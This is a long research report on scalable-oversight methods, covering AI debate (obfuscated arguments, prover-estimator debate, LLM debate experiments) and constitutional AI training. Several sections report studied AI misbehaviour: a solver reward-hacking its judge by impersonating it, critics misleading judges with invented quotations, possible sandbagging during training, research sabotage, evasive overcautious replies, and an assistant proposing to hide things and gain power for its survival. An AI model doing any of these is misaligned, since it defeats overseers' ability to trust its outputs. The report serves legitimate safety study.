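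The team also didn't know what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance than that, so a concession might mean very little. Its meaning depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to conclude. The team gave judges a rule of thumb but was fairly sure it was wrong.

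The rules also required judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. If a judge follows this instruction well, honesty is the best strategy. But early in training both AI systems may be dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives neither of them a reason to become slightly more honest.

The team did most of the testing internally and preferred quick changes to controlled comparisons between sets of rules. The log is therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but weaker evidence that the fixes work. Filan asked how anyone could know that rules that held up against people were good enough for training powerful AI, and Barnes did not expect to be able to give strong assurance.

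### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They had found no rule that fixed this problem.

An early sign of this came from a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, when Barnes played both sides. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

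Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably do that could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

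The researchers didn't expect this particular example to fool a judge, because the honest debater might explain that checking a proof is much easier than searching a huge range of numbers. Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as the researchers could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were also long. Two already had about 20 to 30 steps when they were far from complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favor the honest side.

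To build such an argument for a false answer, a debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. In formal logic, exactly one of these two steps is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting both steps in the same way gives four steps, still with only one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and a debate that follows one path at random reaches the false one about once in a thousand attempts.

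The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge trusts long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, dishonest ones will succeed, but distrusting such arguments means rejecting honest ones too.

This is like the prime-counting game, except that Bob can't tell which half to pick. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can essentially be trusted only with conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. A reader suggested that both sides write out their whole argument beforehand and quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this works, but only when the argument is short enough to write down. Amplification has the same problem when the assistant can't answer one of Hugh's subquestions, because nobody may notice without examining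 the whole tree.

### Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed the version in which one side writes out its whole argument, the opponent names a single step, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation, and that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A person checking a contract might read only a few sentences, however long the contract is. This requires the AI to be able to produce a complete argument that people could in principle have checked themselves.

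The rules also allowed for human judgments that vary. In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If its opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if close to 3/4 of them see the flaw.

The number of judgments needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much small errors in such estimates can change the final result. When *K* is 1, the protocol checks an estimate to within 1/600, and the formula gives about 20 million judgments for the one disputed step. No company would pay for that many, even though the number counts as a constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

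In theory, the judge can spend much less time reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers debates about computations made of simple logical operations. If a computation has about a million operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation the opponent disputes, and three for its inputs and output. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters. Obfuscated arguments make it hard to find the step to dispute, although the judge can check it very quickly once somebody has found it.

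Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the next round examines that subclaim. She gains points if right about the direction of his error and loses points if wrong.

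Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she has little to gain. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this on average with not much more computation than Alice uses, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts.

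An honest Alice must also be able to win, but Bob could damage a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each part. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

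For instance, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the result, so ρ is 10. With three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ⁴. That minimum is 1/256 for arguments like the drug example and 1/10,000 for arguments like the proof. The smaller it is, the more computation Bob needs to hold a dishonest Alice's reward below it.

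If Alice can find only fragile arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe, since a dishonest Alice still doesn't benefit, but it makes debate useless for that question. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) reported that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. They did not know how often that is true in practice, or whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

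Barnes admired the proof but replied that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Developers could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting long arguments that were honest, and Barnes doesn't think the new protocol does that for the original examples. Irving agreed with Barnes's general assessment and added that later experiments, with or without debate, had been too weak to detect the problem.

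Writing the scheme as mathematics did not prevent mistakes. The main theorem in the first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation* was wrong because the paper's definition of stability limited changes in the probability of a subclaim given the others, when it should have limited changes in the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

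A reader also asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge, and that the researchers had taken this for granted for years and failed to say so explicitly. The assumption appeared only in the mathematics, as a set of functions that both debaters can use.

### A safety case with blank spaces

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before it relied on debate. Its example is an AI that does AI research in an offline data center and could sabotage that research. The company would have to show that the AI had learned to play debate well, that playing well means mostly giving correct answers, that this would remain true during use, and that the occasional error would do no serious harm.

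They didn't know how to show that stability holds for the questions such an AI would face, so they left that evidence blank. They also knew of no reliable way to rule out that an AI was deliberately avoiding some winning strategies during training, perhaps to hide certain counterarguments from people. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

They also noticed that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a dishonest debater could again use the same term in different senses in different subclaims. The rule meant to deal with obfuscation therefore brings back this earlier problem. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine the two fixes.

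### Gaps in the text and faults in the idea

The 2018 paper had anticipated some of these problems, which makes it easier to tell omissions from mistakes.

| Problem | What Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion and looping | Debaters take turns making short statements; nothing requires an answer or forbids repetition | Gap |
| Misleading framing | Judges can punish misleading behavior that the other side exposes | Gap, since an opponent who may attack only one claim can't easily expose it |
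| Exaggerated probabilities | Debaters maximize their chance of winning; graded scores and stated confidence are possible variations | Faulty rule with a known replacement |
| Shifting meanings | The theory covers problems whose intermediate steps fit in short statements | Limit of the original game, which cross-examination may extend |
| Obfuscated arguments | Debaters have unlimited computing power | Fault in the idea |

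The gaps in the paper mattered, although a longer text could have filled them. A team running free-text debates and a team using structured rounds would both have been following the paper, but the first would have found that a dishonest debater could refuse to answer. Without controlled comparisons, nobody can say how much their results would have differed.

More detail would not have prevented the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Irving and colleagues had already stated the assumption that failed. They had called it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The physics debates suggest that lying can be easier when an argument is too long to write out and too fragile for the estimator's rules. Barnes still hopes for a protocol that can recognize when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw, as a mathematician might quickly spot a false lemma in the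 proof of a primality test, but nobody has designed one.

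## Which choices decide whether debate between language models works?

The physics debates used people because language models could not yet argue well enough. By 2024 they could, and researchers could run thousands of debates. Some experiments found that debate made judges much more accurate, and others found no benefit. The experiments differed in what the judge could read, whether the debaters chose their own sides, and what the researchers compared debate with.

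### Early results

Humans wrote the arguments in the earliest tests. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed judges one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a long text, and found that the arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added counter-arguments and let judges look at the text itself, with five minutes for each decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the text and some quotations, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of arguments, which was not a significant difference.

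The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues in which the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge could read only the certified quotations they showed. The baseline was consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer unopposed. Judges were more accurate after a debate between skilled people than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

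*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported clear gains from debate between language models on the same kind of task. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges did so 88%, 78% and 60% of the time. Picking the most persuasive of several arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

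In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In some, only the debaters could read a text, while in others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge working alone only when there was a hidden text. Even then, debate did no better than giving the judge the text. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from debaters finding the right passages rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments.

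Consultancy was also easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. These experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. Assigning answers this way is meant to imitate a worst case, in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. But it departs from the 2018 proposal, in which the debaters state their own answers.

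When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, it convinced the judge equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. In the matching version of debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to argue against it. Compared with consultancy, the judge was slightly less likely to accept the chosen answer when it was right, but much more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

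### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides. A proposer model writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. Each then speaks twice more, and a weaker judge that can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

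They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones. For each kind,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.378.

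The first version covered five combinations of models and tasks, with three on programming problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added three on mathematics.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge sees only the solution | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
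| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Math | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Math | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Math | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

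Debate beat consultancy in three of the original five combinations and in five of all eight. But in the gpt-oss math debates, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. A researcher who used the solution alone as the baseline would have reported no gain from debate.

For the larger Qwen pair on code, the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt gave the judge four instructions: work through an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, name a failing input before rejecting a program, and accept when in doubt. With these instructions, debate scored 14.0 points higher than consultancy. Elasky and colleagues deleted them after finding debates in which the judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected programs that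 both debaters considered correct. The lead then fell to 7.3 points, as consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge as well as debater, debate led by 3.3 points under the original prompt and by 1.9 under the simpler one, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The debaters' speeches stayed the same, so these are controlled comparisons. They also meet this report's test for underdetermination, because two teams could run identical debates and one would report a 14-point benefit while the other found no reliable benefit. No single prompt was best for every judge. The simpler one lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in debates on code from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

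### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions that predict where debate helps. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two combinations that showed no gain on code, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse.

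The judges in those two combinations also did less checking after a critic had spoken. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates. In the three successful combinations, the figure was always at least 78%. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two cases, so we can't tell from the data whether one failure alone would cancel the benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis because it rests on five combinations. Developers could test for it before using debate, but only on tasks where they already know the answers.

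Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 might favor debate by rewarding judges who say "correct" and "wrong" about equally often. Balanced guessing does score higher. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses scores 0.50 by saying "correct" half the time and about 0.40 by saying it 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, this effect could account for only about one point of the 14-point gain in macro-F1. Raw accuracy on those problems rose by 7.6 points.

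He also thought that letting the critic agree makes the setup closer to more elaborate grading than to debate, since the two models are not adversaries. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and plan to test adversarial versions too. Their results are good evidence that an independent critique can help a judge, but their experiments didn't test whether honest arguments win when the critic gains by lying.

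The answer key can also change the result. One task in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, described a date range that includes both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the automatic test required nine. In earlier debates on these problems, judges approved 90% of the solutions that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Their automated review flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

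### Training against a fixed judge

Most of these experiments used debate only to judge answers, although Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case in which training debaters made judges more accurate. The debaters argued assigned sides of questions about a text the judges could not see.

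Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style math problems with no hidden text. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The model plays two roles: Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If Alice gets six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The judge never changes, and the debate training doesn't use the correct answers.

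Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though Alice's reward kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

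The model trained without Bob had learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly nine in ten of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these behaviors in debate, but still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

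The comparison is not perfectly controlled. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, so the model changed less at each step. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower learning.

### Word limits, prompts and weaker judges

Debate training also needed a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Irving and colleagues had asked for short statements but not said how short. Khan and colleagues had already limited debaters to 150 words per argument, partly because of the same bias in AI judges.

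Kenton and colleagues tried word limits of 50, 100 and 150 and found similar peak accuracy with each. At 150 words, the debater Bob started using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. However, a word limit makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critics.

Bob's instructions mattered much less than this limit. He learned the same behavior whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against Alice, because he was rewarded only for getting Alice's answer rejected. Even when Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, her accuracy recovered to a similar peak during training. A debater's prompt may therefore matter less as training goes on, while a judge that never trains keeps following its prompt.

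Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Alice then learned to exploit it sooner. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a trend in the same direction among judges from one model family, in experiments without a critic. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing her accuracy close to what it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The debates were unpleasant to read, with Bob inventing quotations from Alice's solution and Alice responding in capital letters.

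In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whatever it was. Bob improved slowly, even though another version of the training showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This fits the condition Elasky and colleagues proposed, since a knowledgeable critic is of little use if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments.

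### A similar experiment in which the critic fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with an experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time, which also trained a solver and a critic on math problems with a weaker, fixed judge. Accuracy rose above the level reached without a critic, but the judge became less reliable and increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When each side had two turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final statement.

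| | Gemini experiment (Kenton) | Qwen experiment (Wells) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Similar to a mathematics olympiad qualifier | Easier competition problems |
| Room to improve at the start | Plenty, in both solving and criticizing | Little, until a cap on reasoning weakened the model |
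| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Runs reported | Four with debate, three without | One random seed |
| Accuracy | Two points above the version without a critic | Above the version without a critic, when the judge was weak |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell as the critic learned |

Kenton and colleagues call the other team's easier problems a key difference between the two experiments. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and recognize most correct solutions. They think this is why that team weakened the model by capping its private reasoning at 768 tokens. Easy problems may also have encouraged the critic to mislead the judge, because an honest critic can win only when the solution is wrong. If nine solutions in ten are correct, an honest critic can win at most one debate in ten.

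But the critiques in the Qwen experiment could also be several times longer, and Kenton and colleagues had seen their own critic dominate the debate without a word limit. The models, judges and training methods differed too, so comparing the two experiments can't identify a cause. The Qwen team blamed the judge's unreliability on rules that rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. But Bob had both advantages in the main Gemini experiment, so they are not enough by themselves to make the judge unreliable.

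Following the theory closely may not prevent such problems either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on prover-estimator debate, the scheme designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still reported misaligned incentives.

### Rebuttals and trained critics

The experiments also had mixed results on whether rebuttals help. Elasky and colleagues removed them and found no measurable change. In the successful combinations, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals gave no advantage with their normal judge but a clear advantage with the weakened judge.

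Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested rebuttals with a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model score them. From the scores, they could calculate what would happen if each side always picked the best of, say, ten attempts. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

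Picking the critic's best attempts made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. But Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment chose among existing solutions to each problem separately, so its solver could not learn a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A trained solver can learn such a trick, and a fixed critic may fail to counter it. The main results also covered only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

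### Human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects false beliefs. They chose ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably be wrong about American policy toward them in the 1970s. About half the human judges started with a false general belief like this one. Judges chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

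The study included 507 people across five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group finished less than eight points above the 50% that guessing would give, and it started below that level, so some of its gain could come from people who dropped a false belief and then guessed.

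Among AI judges with no added beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (just short of statistical significance) and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still far more accurate than the human judges, but the finding in the title is about whether debate corrects mistakes, not which judges are most accurate.

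Carro and colleagues also wrote true or false beliefs into the models' prompts. When the beliefs were false, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model may defend such a belief only because the prompt tells it to, so these figures are weak evidence about how models would correct their own mistakes.

Irving and colleagues described a single judge, but developers can use several. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy further. Neither voting nor enlarging the panel from three to seven significantly helped AI judges. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

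Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels had different personas as well as different models, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

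Errors by AI judges matter more in training than in a single verdict. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a few wrong judgments can cause a large error in what a model learns. It also describes cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

### Which effects come from controlled comparisons

| Choice | Study | Size of effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
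| Hidden or visible text | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Clear gain over a judge alone when hidden; little or none when visible | One study, but mostly different tasks |
| Assigned or chosen sides | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | With chosen sides, judges rejected wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy | Controlled |
| Baseline | Khan and colleagues | AI judges: 28 points above no help, 22 above consultancy; people: 28 and 10 | Controlled |
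| Judge's prompt | Elasky and colleagues | Lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 | Controlled |
| Stronger judge | Elasky and colleagues | Lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 | Controlled |
| Rebuttals | Elasky and colleagues | No measurable change | Controlled |
| Rebuttals with a weakened judge | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Judge more reliable, solver more accurate | Controlled |
| Critic during training | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Peak accuracy up 2.1 points and more stable | Mostly controlled; learning rate also changed |
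| No word limit | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Critic won almost every debate | Preliminary runs |
| Difficulty of the problems | Gemini and Qwen experiments | Judge stayed reliable in one and got worse in the other | Comparison between papers only |
| Human or AI judge | Carro and colleagues | People gained 16.3 points; AI judges ranged from −24.8 to +5.6 | One study, but very different starting accuracy |

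A team could train the same models on easy and hard problems, with short and long critiques, to test whether easy problems or long critiques explain why the Gemini and Qwen experiments had different results. If the critic fooled the judge only on easy problems, developers could choose harder ones and allow long critiques. If the critic fooled the judge whenever critiques were long, developers would have to keep the 150-word limit, even for mistakes that take longer to explain.

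## What does constitutional training settle that the constitution does not?

Constitutional training also relies on an AI judge, but the judge applies written principles, without a debate. The amplification and debate proposals left most of the implementation to later researchers, whereas Bai and colleagues published their principles together with a training procedure. The principles describe which answers are better but not how a model should learn this, so a developer who copies only the constitution has to work out the training separately.

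### The procedure

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained on human ratings to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then picked one of 16 principles at random and told the model to criticize its answer using that principle and rewrite it. The new answer was that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. After four rounds of criticism and revision, they fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, which means they trained it further on this smaller set of examples.

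In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt. Given both answers and another randomly chosen principle, a separate judge model estimated the probability that each answer was better. A preference model learned from these probabilities to score any answer, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to produce answers that scored highly. People still judged helpfulness.

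| Step | Choice the principles don't make | What Bai and colleagues did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticize | Whether to criticize before revising | Yes | A clear benefit only with small models |
| Pick principles | How many, and how to combine them | One of 16 at random each time | The number had no clear effect on harmlessness |
| Revise | How many times | Four | Each revision was less harmful but also less helpful |
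| Fine-tune | How many ordinary answers to include | Two for each of 135,296 helpful requests | No comparison |
| Judge | Which model judges, and how confident its labels are | A model without assistant training, using its own probabilities | Much better than rounding to 0 or 1 |
| Train the preference model | How to balance helpfulness and harmlessness | 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI ones | No comparison |

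Picking principles at random avoids deciding how to weigh them. With four picks from 16, the chance that a given principle affects the revisions of a given prompt is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. If two principles conflict, the judge never receives them together, and the preference model learns a blend of both sets of judgments. A developer could instead have the judge apply every principle to every pair of responses and average the results, but this would take 16 times as many judgments.

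The constitution also doesn't specify when to stop revising. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision already refuses and suggests food banks, and in the second critique the model describes this answer as perfect. In the third critique it recommends stronger language, and the revised answer adds "Please do not commit a crime." In the fourth it writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the revised answer no longer mentions it.

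The confidence of the labels affects how strongly the assistant learns each verdict. If two answers' scores differ by *d*, the preference model predicts that the judge will favor the higher one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)). A label of 99% therefore trains it toward a gap of about 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of about 0.4. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80%, without changing the verdicts, helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Bai and colleagues described these improvements as qualitative, so their size is hard to judge.

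Too much training made the assistant overly harsh, or made it tell people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to hostile prompts. After seeing this, the researchers reworded some of the constitution's principles to steer the judge away from overreactive and accusatory answers.

The main comparison with human feedback also depended on what the researchers told their raters. They found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. But they had told the people testing the models that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. The raters who trained the older kind of assistant had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion, so that assistant was rated lower for behavior its own raters had encouraged. The test is fair if people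 want assistants that explain themselves, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of replacing human ratings with principles.

### One general principle or many specific ones

If the number of principles hardly affects harmlessness, a single broad one may be enough. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested the instruction to do what is best for humanity. In practice they used nine versions, such as asking which answer is less of a threat to humanity, and again picked one at random for each comparison.

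Kundu and colleagues compared the general principle with principles aimed at five specific traits: a stated desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication or an identity of its own, and a taste for risk. In the cleanest comparison, both preference models learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, and only the principles used to judge the answers differed. The test questions covered, for instance, whether an AI would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. For some traits, the general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones. It did worst on the desire for an identity, where the preference model favored the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity.

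The general principle was effective only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse. A developer who tried the same principle on a smaller model might therefore conclude that general principles don't work.

The results also depended on which model wrote the answers for the judge to compare. Kundu and colleagues tried models with 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters while keeping the questions, the specific principles and the judge the same. Answers from the smallest model produced the best preference model, which few people would guess from reading a constitution. This may be because its pairs of answers differed more from each other.

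The researchers then trained assistants with and without human comparisons of helpfulness. They asked assistants what they would do if others might take away something essential to their survival. One trained on the 2022 principles suggested hiding the thing and building up its own power. One trained on the general principle and the helpfulness comparisons said it would not use deception to ensure its survival. One trained on the general principle without those comparisons recommended asking human experts.

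That last assistant became more evasive after about 250 training steps. It was the least harmful of the three on a scale of absolute harmfulness. But it did worse when people compared answers side by side, because the researchers had again told them to penalize evasion. So whether leaving out the helpfulness data makes an assistant safer depends on which measure a developer uses.

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a general principle leaves its interpretation to the AI, which probably relies on its training text. Different judges may read the same principle differently, especially if it is general. Specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, but somebody has to choose them. *C3AI* (2025) describes one statistical method for choosing principles, which cut Anthropic's 58 to 15 before training.

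### Turning public opinion into principles

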